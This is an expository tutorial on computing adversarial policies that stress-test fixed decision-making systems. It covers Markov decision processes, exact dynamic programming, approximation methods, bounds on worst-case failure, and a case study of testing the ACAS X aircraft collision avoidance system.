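# Finding adversarial policies when the state space is too large for exact dynamic programming

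## The adversary's problem and its exact solution

An adversarial policy is a rule for making another decision-making system fail. At each step of a run, it uses the current situation to choose the gust of wind, sensor error or opposing move that will do the most harm by the end of the run. Engineers use adversarial policies to look for flaws in aircraft collision avoidance software and self-driving cars before anyone relies on them. Machine learning researchers use them to measure how badly a player that beats ordinary opponents can lose to an unusual one. The system under attack is called the *victim*, and its policy does not learn or adapt during the attack.

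If a problem has a modest number of distinct situations, a computer can find the best adversarial policy exactly using dynamic programming, a technique from the 1950s. Most systems that people want to test are too big for this, so testers approximate the exact calculation. On a very small problem, a reader can do the exact calculation by hand.

### Markov decision processes

The calculation needs a model of repeated choice under uncertainty, and the standard one is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray (2022), in the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, build it from five ingredients:

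- a set of states S, the situations that can arise
- a set of actions A
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for every step of delay

"Markov" means the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there. Anything in the past that still matters can be included in the state, so the assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. For example, if the best action depends on how much time is left, the modeller adds the remaining time to the state.

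A *policy* π assigns an action π(s) to each state. The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward that a decision-maker can expect when starting in s and following the policy from then on. Values in neighbouring states constrain each other, since the value of being here is the reward now plus the average value of wherever the next step leads:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′)

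where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is the Bellman equation for a given policy, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It amounts to one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve the whole set directly. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the policy's own choice:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Because the equation contains a maximum, linear algebra is no longer enough to solve it. *Value iteration* starts from any finite guess, such as zero everywhere, and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the right-hand side of the equation. With γ below 1, the values converge to the correct ones. The iteration can stop once no value changes by more than δ in a sweep, since every value then lies within δγ/(1 − γ) of the truth. For δ = 0.01, that is an error of at most 0.09 when γ is 0.9, but 0.99 when γ is 0.99, so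 a larger γ requires more sweeps to guarantee the same accuracy. The best policy then picks, in each state, the action that achieves the maximum.

When every run ends after a limited number of steps, the solver can use *backward induction*, which needs only one pass. It starts at the final states, whose values are known, and works backward one step at a time.

### Folding the victim into the environment

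An adversary and a victim in the same environment look like two players in a game, and games are harder than MDPs because each side's best move depends on what the other will do. A fixed victim removes that difficulty. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, a study of attacks on simulated wrestling and football-playing robots, set out the reduction. They begin with a two-player Markov game, in which the next state depends on the current state, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. The victim draws b from an unchanging distribution π_v(b | s). Averaging over b leaves a transition model that contains only the adversary's action:

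T_adv(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_v(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

with the sum over the victim's actions b. The adversary's reward averages in the same way. What remains is an ordinary single-player MDP in which the victim's behaviour is one more fact about how the world responds, like friction.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a frozen victim is realistic for the systems where attacks would matter most, because the normal practice in safety-critical engineering is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. If the victim did learn during the attack, T_adv would change over time and the reduction would fail. A victim with memory is a lesser problem. Its next move depends on its memory as well as the visible scene, so the state has to include that memory.

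An adversary that cannot see the full state has a harder problem, but it can still treat the victim as part of the environment. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which covers attacks in games with several agents on each side, proves for the zero-sum case that if the victims' joint policy stays fixed, the environment's transitions depend only on the adversaries' actions.

The adversary may not know T_adv. The victim is often a *black box*, a system that the attacker can run but not inspect. Gleave and colleagues point out that T_adv is then unknown even to an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly. The attacker has to learn from trial runs, whereas exact dynamic programming needs the actual probabilities.

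### What the adversary controls

The adversary's actions can be *disturbances*, the random elements of the environment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), which presents a method for finding likely failures in simulation, includes wind strength, wind direction, and the movements of pedestrians and other vehicles among the disturbances. The tester assigns each disturbance a probability, based on data or expert judgment, to distinguish plausible failures from very unlikely ones.

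The adversary can instead control what the victim observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this case. When the world is in state s, the adversary shows the victim a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), such as all the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The victim acts on ŝ, but the world transitions from the true state s. The adversary's action is therefore the false state. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) formulates this as an MDP, with a penalty large enough that the best adversary never chooses a state outside the permitted set.

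Zhang and colleagues also prove that a Bellman equation holds here, with a minimum over false states in place of the maximum over actions, and that repeated updates converge to the victim's value under the worst possible sensor attack. In their three-state example, a policy that is optimal without interference receives no reward under attack, while a random policy still receives some. The adversary's problem is this simple only when the victim's policy is fixed. For a defender choosing a policy, they prove that there may be none that is best in every state against its own strongest attacker.

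The adversary may instead control an opponent and influence the victim only through moves that the game allows. Gleave and colleagues chose this setting because it is physically realistic. A pedestrian can change what a car's camera records by stepping into the road, but cannot alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

Testers can combine these powers. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a crosswalk test in which a single action sets both the pedestrian's motion and the noise in the car's sensors.

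### The conversion

Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray give a general recipe for turning a victim's MDP into an adversary's MDP, in which the adversary controls all of the randomness in the original problem. In the original, the victim takes action π(s) in state s, and the next state is drawn at random according to T. The adversary's MDP has the same states, but the adversary chooses the next state directly, so its set of actions is the set of states and transitions are deterministic.

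An adversary with that much power could jump straight to disaster, so the reward has to make implausible jumps costly:

R′(s, a) = −R(s, π(s)) + λ log T(a | s, π(s))

Here a is the next state that the adversary picks. The first term is the victim's reward with its sign flipped, so the adversary gains whatever the victim loses. The second term penalizes transitions that were unlikely under the original model. It uses the natural logarithm of the transition's probability, so the penalty is zero for a transition that was certain, 2.303λ for a one-in-ten transition, and 4.605λ for a one-in-a-hundred transition. An impossible transition has an infinite penalty, which rules it out.

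The logarithm is there because an MDP adds rewards, whereas the probability of a path is the product of its step probabilities. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the second terms add up to λ times the log probability of the whole path.

The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight plausibility gets relative to harm. With a large λ, the adversary stays close to normal events, while with a small λ it accepts very unlikely events for a little extra damage. At λ = 0 the second term disappears, and so does the bar on impossible transitions, so a tester has to exclude those transitions separately.

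Often the tester has a definite failure in mind, such as a collision, and wants the likeliest way for it to happen. For this Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray change the reward to:

- −∞ if s is a final state and not a failure
- 0 if s is a final state and a failure
- log T(a | s, π(s)) in every other state

The adversary's objective leaves out the victim's own reward. Any run that ends without a failure scores −∞, and any run that ends in one scores the log of its probability, so the most likely failure scores highest. Lee and colleagues focus on likelihood because in many domains some failure is nearly always reachable. An oncoming car can swerve across the line at the last moment and leave no escape, whatever the software does, so an engineer learns very little from knowing that such a crash exists.

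Because the adversary's actions have certain outcomes, a fixed list of next states from a known starting state can replace a policy. Finding the best list is a shortest-path problem. Each possible transition is an edge whose length is minus the log of its probability, and the most likely failure is the shortest path to a failure state. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) proved this equivalence for Markov chains, and an MDP becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. With a limit of h steps and m possible transitions, the search takes time proportional to h times m. This method requires the adversary to control everything random. If it controls the wind but not the engine failures, outcomes are still partly random, and the solver needs the full Bellman equation with its sum over next states.

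A discount factor γ below 1 also changes what the adversary maximizes. Its total becomes the log probability of the first step, plus γ times that of the second, plus γ² times that of the third, and so on, which is no longer the log probability of the path. Unlikely events are penalized less the later they happen, so the search favors failures whose improbable steps come late. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1 for this reason, which is safe when every run ends after finitely many steps. *Algorithms for Decision Making* also notes, in its appendix on search, that search problems usually have no discount, but its conversion code passes the original γ through unchanged, so anyone who starts from a discounted model has to reset it.

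### A worked example

Suppose the victim steers a vehicle toward an obstacle. There are four states: Far, Near, Safe and Crash. The last two end the run, and Crash is the only failure. Under the victim's policy the transition probabilities are:

| From | to Safe | to Near | to Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Near | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

Take the most-likely-failure reward first and work backward. Crash has value 0 and Safe has value −∞. From Near, going to Safe gives −∞ and going to Crash gives ln 0.2 = −1.609, so the value of Near is −1.609. From Far there are three options:

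- Safe: ln 0.89 + (−∞) = −∞
- Crash: ln 0.01 + 0 = −4.605
- Near: ln 0.10 + (−1.609) = −2.303 − 1.609 = −3.912

The best next state is Near, so the value of Far is −3.912 and the adversary's path is Far, Near, Crash. Undoing the logarithm gives a probability of 0.02, which matches 0.10 × 0.20. The direct crash has probability 0.01, so the victim is twice as likely to drift close first and crash from there. Someone who looked only one step ahead from Far might have chosen the direct crash.

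A small change to the numbers shows how discounting can distort the result. If the direct crash has probability 0.022 and Safe has 0.878, the direct crash becomes the likelier failure, at 0.022 against 0.02 for the route through Near. The direct crash scores ln 0.022 = −3.817. With γ = 0.9, the route through Near scores −2.303 − 0.9 × 1.609 = −3.751, which is higher, so a discounted adversary chooses the less likely failure.

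Now go back to the original table and use the λ-weighted reward, with a cost of 1 to the victim for a crash, no other rewards and no discount. Crash is worth 1 to the adversary and Safe is worth 0. The adversary in Far compares:

- Safe: λ ln 0.89 = −0.117λ
- Crash directly: 1 − 4.605λ
- Near, then Crash: 1 − 3.912λ

For any positive λ, the route through Near beats the direct crash. It beats Safe only if 1 − 3.912λ is greater than −0.117λ, which means λ must be below 1/3.795, or about 0.263. Above that, the best adversarial policy from Far is to let the vehicle pass safely, because the added penalty for an unlikely crash outweighs the gain from it. The threshold is higher for runs that start from Near, where a crash is much more likely, and the adversary crashes the vehicle for any λ below about 0.721. The threshold also scales with the crash cost, so λ can be interpreted only if the units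 of the victim's reward are known. A crash cost of 1,000, for example, would move the first threshold to about 263.

The number 3.795 is the logarithm of 44.5, the ratio of the probability of the safe passage from Far (0.89) to that of the best crash (0.02). It matters in practice because approximate solvers often cannot use a penalty of −∞, which does not distinguish between a harmless run that nearly failed and one that did not. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray suggest a finite penalty instead, perhaps one that depends on how far apart the vehicles were when they passed. Lee and colleagues do this too, and note that the gap between the scores for failing and not failing must be "sufficiently large". In this example, the adversary prefers the safe run if the penalty for ending in Safe is less than 3.795. This is the same figure as before because a crash cost of 1 at weight λ poses the same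 problem as a penalty of 1/λ for not crashing.

### Three goals of testing

"Find out how this system fails" can mean several things. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three:

- *Falsification* looks for any sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure.
- *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.
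- *Failure probability estimation* asks how likely the system is to fail at all.

In the example, either crash path is enough for falsification, and the path through Near is the most likely failure. Computing the probability of failure requires no adversary, because it means adding up all the crash paths instead of choosing the best one. The probability comes from the Bellman equation for the victim's own policy, with a value of 1 for Crash and 0 for Safe. This gives a failure probability of 0.20 from Near and 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.03 from Far.

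The gap between 0.02 and 0.03 is small only because the example has two ways to crash. Suppose a regulator demands a crash probability of at most 0.025. The system fails that requirement, but neither path alone is enough to prove it, so the tester has to produce both. Han and colleagues found that the most probable single path is often far from enough to refute a probability requirement. In their experiments on a protocol for electing a leader among computers in a ring, the number of paths in a full refutation could grow double-exponentially with inputs such as the number of computers and rounds.

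The probability of the most likely failure bounds the probability of any other single failure, but not the total probability of failure. A thousand separate failure paths with a probability of one in 100,000 each add up to a 1% chance of failure. Koren and colleagues' statement that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of failures is therefore right only for individual failures. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray suggest that designers can feel more confident in a policy if its most likely failure is extremely implausible. That seems reasonable when there are few ways to fail, but much weaker when there are many.

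An exact solution to the falsification problem can also prove safety, at least within the model. If the value of Far had been −∞, no sequence of possible transitions would lead from Far to a crash. This proof requires checking every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list.

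## When the exact solution becomes infeasible, and what replaces it

The vehicle problem has four states, a complete table of probabilities and an adversary that can see everything. Real tests usually lack at least one of these features. Four obstacles can make the exact calculation infeasible, and a method that removes one may leave the others.

### Four obstacles

The most familiar obstacle is having too many states. Dynamic programming stores a value for every state, and each new variable multiplies the number of states. If a tester divides each variable into 100 levels, three variables give a million states, and the value function takes up 8 MB at 8 bytes per state. Six variables give 10^12 states and 8 TB. Two aircraft in open sky need about nine variables, three for their relative position and three for each velocity, which give 10^18 states and 8 million TB.

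Careless storage can make an exact solution take far more memory than necessary. *Policy Validation*, a chapter by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, converts a victim's MDP into an adversary's. Its code builds an |S| × |S| array of rewards and an |S| × |S| × |S| array of transition probabilities. With 10,000 states, that means 10^8 rewards and 10^12 transition entries, or 0.8 GB and 8 TB. The adversary's actions are deterministic, so for each state and action, one transition entry is 1 and the other 9,999 are 0. A program that skips this array and uses the chosen next state directly can solve a 10,000-state problem on a laptop. The value function is harder to shrink, since it must store a number for every state that the adversary might reach.

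The adversary may also have too many actions. Computing the maximum in the Bellman equation requires comparing all of them in every state. After the conversion, the actions are the possible next states, so 10,000 states require up to 10^8 comparisons per sweep. The number of actions grows much faster when the adversary sets several disturbances at once. If it controls 20 cars and each car has five possible accelerations, it has 5^20 joint actions, or about 95 trillion. If a disturbance is continuous, such as a force, the actions can't all be listed, and finding the maximum becomes an optimization problem of its own.

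Exact dynamic programming is also infeasible when the transition model T is unknown, as it usually is with a black-box victim, and more memory or faster computers do not help. Estimating T from trial runs would require a probability for every combination of state, action and next state.

Finally, the adversary may not see the whole state. It then has to act on either its history of observations or the probability of each possible state. With 10 possible observations per step, there are 10^20 possible histories after 20 steps. Tracking probabilities is no easier, because with 10,000 states the list of probabilities is a point in a continuous 9,999-dimensional space, and the adversary needs a value for every point.

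### The curse of dimensionality

Bellman named the growth in the number of states the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957. Memory was the tightest limit at the time. In *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) proposed using more computing time to save memory "which does not exist", by representing the value function as a polynomial and storing only its coefficients. At 100 points per variable, they counted 10^6 stored values for three variables and 10^10 for five, against 56 and 252 coefficients for a polynomial of degree five. This helps only if some polynomial of that degree is close to the true value function. That is doubtful in safety testing, where the value can jump because a few centimetres can separate a crash from a near miss.

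Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could avoid the curse altogether. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved that in the worst case none can. They considered problems with n continuous state variables and m continuous action variables, in which rewards and transition densities change at a limited rate. An algorithm may ask for the reward or the transition density at any points it likes. To find the value function to within ε everywhere, it needs a number of questions of order

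(1 / ((1 − γ)² ε))^(2n + m)

and known methods match this. The exponent is 2n + m because a transition density depends on the current state (n numbers), the next state (another n) and the action (m). With three state variables and one action variable, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of questions by 2^7, or 128. With six and two, it multiplies the number by 16,384.

The proof is a kind of adversarial argument. Chow and Tsitsiklis divide all combinations of state, next state and action into small cells. An algorithm that makes too few queries leaves many cells unexamined. They then change the problem inside those cells by shifting a little probability toward states where the value function is lower. The algorithm's queries give the same results as before, so it returns the same value function for both problems, but the true value functions differ by more than 2ε. The algorithm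 must therefore be wrong by more than ε on at least one of the problems.

This result concerns values, but a tester mainly wants a policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis extended the bound to near-optimal policies in a short remark in the 1989 paper. In a 2007 erratum they withdrew that argument as insufficient, but called the claim itself "most likely to be true". The theorem also assumes that transitions have a smooth probability density, so it applies to an adversary that perturbs a noisy system but not directly to one that picks the next state outright.

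Restricting the adversary to a short list of actions does not help much. Rust, Traub and Woźniakowski (2002), in *Is There a Curse of Dimensionality for Contraction Fixed Points*, note that the computation required for an error of ε with d state variables is still at least of order ε^(−2d). They describe two alternatives: accept a randomized algorithm that is accurate on average, or restrict attention to problems with special structure. Rust had shown in 1997 that value iteration on a random sample of states needs only polynomial time for some problems with finitely many actions. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on "Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality"*, proved that these problems are a narrow class. Only about log(d) of the d variables can meaningfully depend on the past, and the rest must behave like fresh random noise. Positions and velocities depend heavily on their past,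 so random sampling helps little with vehicles or robots. Exploiting special structure is more promising, for example when a problem splits into parts that hardly affect each other.

### Optimal attacks in polynomial time

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can compute the best attack on a fixed victim in polynomial time, which appears to contradict all this. The attacker may alter the true state, the victim's observation, action or reward, or any combination of these. The proof divides each time step into four moments, one for each kind of interference, and includes in the attacker's state whatever has already happened within the step. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP, with a discount of γ^(1/4) per moment so that a full step is still discounted by γ. The number of states in this MDP is roughly the product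 of the numbers of original states, observations, actions and possible rewards.

The exact solution takes time polynomial in the size of the original problem's description, which lists every state. If the states come from k variables with 100 values each, the list has 100^k entries. If an algorithm's running time grows with the square of the list's length, each extra variable multiplies that time by 10,000. Victims with memory also make the description very large, because it must list the victim's response to every possible history. The theorem therefore shows that attacking a fixed victim is little harder than solving an MDP of the same size, but solving that MDP exactly is still infeasible when it has too many states.

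McMahan and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 10 × 10 cells, where a victim has 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding lava. Without an attack, the victim scores 3. The attacker could interfere only in two regions near the other corners. The best attack on the victim's perceived position reduced its score to −100, and the best attack on its actions to −160. A victim that planned for such attacks passed between the two regions and still scored 3. In general, though, if the attacker can falsify observations, even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute.

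There is a useful exception when the environment and the victim's policy are both linear in a known list of features. The attacker's problem is then linear too, and its dimension is at most one more than the larger of the environment's and the policy's. The computation required therefore depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Neural network victims generally do not have this form, so testers have to approximate.

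### Approximating the value function

The mildest approximation is a coarse grid. The solver stores values only at the grid points and estimates all others by *interpolation*. With one variable, a state s between grid points s₁ and s₂ gets the value

V(s) = w V(s₁) + (1 − w) V(s₂), where w = (s₂ − s) / (s₂ − s₁)

Value iteration then runs as before, but only at the grid points, and uses this formula whenever a next state falls between them. Using 10 points per variable instead of 100 cuts a six-variable value function from 8 TB to 8 MB.

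With d variables, the simplest version averages the 2^d corners of the surrounding cell. *Approximate Value Functions*, another chapter of the textbook by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, describes dividing each cell into simplexes, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles, and averaging only d + 1 corners, which is 7 instead of 64 for six variables. This speeds up each lookup, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with d. LaValle's *Using interpolation for continuous state spaces* puts the practical limit at about six variables. Coarse grids can also miss failures. If the states that lead to a crash form a strip thinner than the grid spacing, every grid point may lie outside it. *Multidimensional Triangulation and Interpolation for Reinforcement Learning* (1996) notes that value functions can be discontinuous and that fine grids are impractical above two dimensions.

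*Fitted value iteration* replaces the grid with a formula V_θ(s), such as a polynomial or neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The solver picks sample states s₁, …, s_m and repeats two steps:

1. Compute a target for each sample: y_i = max over a of [ R(s_i, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s_i, a) V_θ(s′) ]
2. Choose θ to minimize the total squared error Σ (V_θ(s_i) − y_i)²

The targets contain T. A solver can avoid it by learning Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. As Buşoniu, De Schutter and Babuška (2010), in *Approximate dynamic programming and reinforcement learning*, explain, a value function requires a model to turn it into actions, whereas with Q the decision-maker simply picks the action with the highest number. *Q-learning* estimates Q from experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it makes the update

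Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is a small learning rate. The one next state that actually occurred stands in for the average over all of them, and many small updates average out the luck. With a neural network, the same bracket multiplies the gradient of Q with respect to the network's parameters, so one update also changes the estimates for similar states. The maximum over a′ remains, so Q-learning is awkward when the adversary has thousands of actions or continuous ones. Tree search can help here by concentrating its simulations on promising actions.

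With a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces η at a suitable rate. With a fitted formula, convergence is no longer guaranteed. *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of the draft textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The formula is V = θx, where x is 1 in one state and 2 in the other, and both states lead to the second. If θ starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, both targets are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the best least-squares fit is θ = 1.08. (The chapter prints 1.2, which is the answer for γ = 1.) Each round multiplies θ by 1.08, so after 100 rounds it is about 2,200, even though θ = 0 would give the correct values exactly.

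Weighting the samples by how often the policy visits each state fixes this example. The first fit becomes 0.92, and θ shrinks toward zero. This works for linear formulas that evaluate a fixed policy, but not for neural networks in general. Interpolation on a grid avoids the problem because a weighted average of stored values cannot exceed the largest of them.

Even without divergence, taking the maximum favors overestimates. The adversary steers toward states that the formula overrates, and errors tend to be largest in regions with few samples. For a tester, this mostly means wasted effort rather than false alarms, since a rollout will show that the predicted crash does not happen. The greater danger is that the formula underrates a real route to failure and the adversary never tries it.

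### Searching for a policy directly

Policy search methods adjust the adversary's policy without first finding the optimal value function. The policy π_θ(a | s) is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities for actions, or the mean and spread of a continuous one. Let J(θ) be its expected total reward. For runs of finite length with no discount, the *policy gradient* is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

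where the sum runs over time steps t and G_t is the total reward from step t to the end. The adversary performs some rollouts, averages the bracket over them and moves θ a small distance in that direction. Actions that preceded high rewards become more likely.

This formula contains neither the transition function T nor a maximum over actions. T drops out of the gradient because the log probability of a rollout is a sum of transition terms and action terms, and only the action terms depend on θ. If some of the state is hidden, the policy can take recent observations or a learned memory as its input, and the formula still holds.

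However, G_t is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the run, so a harmless action can get credit for a crash it did not cause. Rare failures are a bigger problem. In the aircraft example in *Policy Validation*, 10,000 simulations of a well-optimized collision avoidance policy produced only three collisions. At that rate, about three-quarters of batches of 1,000 rollouts would contain no collisions, and an adversary rewarded only for collisions would learn nothing from those batches. This is another reason to reward near misses.

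*Actor-critic* methods reduce the noise by learning two things at once. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimated value function V_w for that policy, with parameters w. After each step they compute how much better things went than the critic expected:

A = r + γ V_w(s′) − V_w(s)

The actor then moves θ in the direction A ∇ log π_θ(a | s), and the critic moves w in the direction A ∇V_w(s). The estimate A varies much less than G_t, but errors in the critic now bias the policy.

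Large steps are risky for all these methods, because rollouts from the old policy contain little information about a very different one. Two algorithms by John Schulman and colleagues limit the step. Let ρ = π_θ(a | s) / π_old(a | s), the factor by which an update changes the probability of an action. *Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), from 2015, maximizes the average of ρA while keeping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, below a fixed limit. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), from 2017, replaces the limit with a simpler objective, the average of

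min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A )

where "clip" forces ρ into the range between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.2, once a good action is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still earns nothing more. PPO discourages large changes but does not forbid them. Both algorithms climb toward a nearby peak in J, and neither can tell whether a higher peak exists elsewhere.

The *cross-entropy method* uses no gradients. It draws a set of candidates from a probability distribution, often a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² for each parameter. A candidate can be a set of policy parameters or simply a fixed sequence of disturbances. The tester runs each candidate, keeps the highest-scoring K, perhaps the best 10 of 100, and refits the distribution to them:

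μ ← (1/K) Σ x_i and σ² ← (1/K) Σ (x_i − μ)²

where x₁, …, x_K are the surviving values. The next round draws from the new distribution. The method needs only a total score for each run, so it can treat the simulator, the victim and any hidden state as one sealed box. It works best with tens or hundreds of parameters, since a large network has far more directions than a few hundred samples can cover. A single normal distribution also tends to settle on one kind of failure and lose the rest.

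These methods differ in how much access to the system they require. The most demanding need the full transition probabilities, or a simulator that the tester can start in any state. Others need only ordinary rollouts from a starting state that the simulator can return to.

| Method | Obstacles it can overcome | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation on a grid | Too many states, up to about six variables | Transition model, or a simulator that starts in any state |
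| Fitted value iteration | Too many states | Transition model, or a simulator that starts in any state |
| Q-learning with a neural network | Too many states, unknown model | Rollouts, or a record of past transitions |
| Policy gradient, actor-critic, TRPO, PPO | All four | Rollouts |
| Cross-entropy method | All four, with few parameters | Rollouts and a total score for each |

If the simulator has other sources of randomness, a fixed sequence of disturbances may crash the victim in one run and not in the next, so the tester has to control the random seed or average over several runs.

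### How good is an approximate adversary?

Overcoming an obstacle in this sense means that the method can run, not that it finds the best adversary. For value-based methods, a standard bound connects the two. Suppose the approximate values are wrong by at most ε in every state, and the adversary always picks the action that looks best according to them. This *greedy* policy earns at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

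less than the optimal one. The reasoning is short. An error of ε in the next state's value changes an action's apparent worth by at most γε. The best action can look worse than it is by that much, and a poor one can look better by the same amount, so a single wrong choice costs at most 2γε. The adversary may make such a mistake at every step, and the discounted total is 2γε (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound.

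With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98. If the value is a probability of failure, the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative even though every estimate is within one percentage point of the truth. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 would require ε to be about 0.00005. Without a discount, the loss can be up to 2ε per step, which adds up to almost 1 over 50 steps. The actual loss is often much smaller, because the errors rarely produce the worst case at every step. But a tester cannot rely on that, and cannot measure ε when there are too many states to check.

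Even a suboptimal adversary gives a *lower bound* on the worst case, because the worst case is the maximum damage over all permitted adversaries. If an attack makes the victim fail in 90 of 100 independent runs, the worst-case failure probability is at least about 0.84, allowing for sampling error at the 95% level. This bound holds even if the training was crude or the learner did not converge. But an attack that uses stronger winds than the specification permits gives no such bound, and a crash in an inaccurate simulator may not happen in reality.

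A failed search does not prove that the victim is safe. The adversary may have had too little training, a badly chosen reward or a network that could not represent the right attack. If the victim survives 10,000 runs with random disturbances, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs under the same random distribution. That bound does not apply to an adversary that chooses disturbances deliberately. Similarly, surviving 10,000 runs against a trained adversary is evidence only about that adversary, though a weakness becomes less likely if several strong and varied searches all fail.

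Ruling out worse attacks takes an *upper bound*, and that needs a different kind of calculation. One approach looks for a function U that satisfies, for every state s and every action a of the adversary,

U(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) U(s′)

Any such U is at least as large as the optimal value in every state, because repeated Bellman updates never raise U and converge to the optimal value. U can approximate the optimal value poorly and still be a valid certificate. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Iterated Bellman Inequalities* (Wang, O'Donoghue and Boyd) finds such functions by solving linear or semidefinite optimization problems, and its method yields both a bound and a usable policy. The paper minimizes costs, so its inequalities are reversed.

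The inequality has to hold in every state, including those that no rollout visits, so the solver must prove it algebraically rather than by sampling. That requires a transition model in a convenient mathematical form, which black-box testers do not have. A certificate can also be true but useless, such as one showing that the failure probability is at most 1. The two kinds of bound are most informative together. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time and a certificate limits every attack to 35%, the tester knows the worst case to within five percentage points, apart from sampling error. If the best available certificate is 100%, only the attack is informative, and the worst case could lie anywhere between its success rate and 100%.

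## Tree search against an aircraft collision avoidance system

A collision avoidance system monitors nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a crash seems imminent. Exact dynamic programming on a grid can handle a simplified version, but the real software has far too many variables. Testers have attacked it with *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which plans by simulating possible futures and focuses on the promising ones.

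### A model small enough for a grid

In the example from *Policy Validation*, an intruder approaches head-on at a constant closing speed. The state consists of the aircraft's altitude relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the time left until the paths meet. The aircraft collide if the intruder is within 50 metres when the time runs out. The penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for each change of advisory, which discourages needless instructions. With 100 levels each for altitude and vertical rate, 41 one-second steps and three advisories (climb, descend or none), the value function has 1.23 million entries and takes up about 10 MB.

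The chapter uses dynamic programming first to find the policy that best balances collisions against changes of advisory, and then to compute the probability of a collision from each state under that policy. The policy is quite safe when more than 20 seconds remain. With less time, some collisions are unavoidable because the aircraft cannot accelerate fast enough.

The table of collision probabilities can also help testers choose starting states that are likely to lead to failures. In one test, runs began 20 seconds before the paths met, with relative altitudes of up to 200 metres and vertical rates of up to 10 metres per second in either direction. (The chapter's text swaps these two ranges, but its plots show them as given here.) Drawing starting states in proportion to their computed collision probability produced 939 simulated collisions, compared with 246 when all starting states were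 equally likely.

Choosing dangerous starting states would exaggerate the risk, so the chapter corrects for it with *importance sampling*. A run from a state drawn five times as often as normal counts as a fifth of a run. The corrected estimate came close to the true collision probability within 10,000 runs, while direct sampling took up to 50,000.

The adversary in this test controls only the starting state, and the rest is left to chance. The table is also only as accurate as the model used to compute it. The chapter's policy assumes that the aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to 1 metre per second squared, and it performs poorly in some states if the real limit is 0.25.

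### The ACAS X prototype

Large aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its logic as hand-written rules. TCAS projects both aircraft's paths forward, chooses the direction that gives the most vertical separation, and issues the weakest advisory that keeps them far enough apart. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed by dynamic programming. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before a standards body accepted the system in 2018.

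The designers of ACAS X could use dynamic programming because they planned with a simplified model, but testers have to attack the finished software in a detailed simulator, where dynamic programming cannot find the best attack. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, seven variables describe each aircraft: three for position, three for orientation and one for airspeed. Two aircraft have 14, far more than the six or so that a grid can handle. Each copy of ACAS X also keeps its own estimates of the other aircraft's motion. The FAA supplied the software as a compiled binary that did not expose this internal state, so the testers could not have built a dynamic programming table even with unlimited memory.

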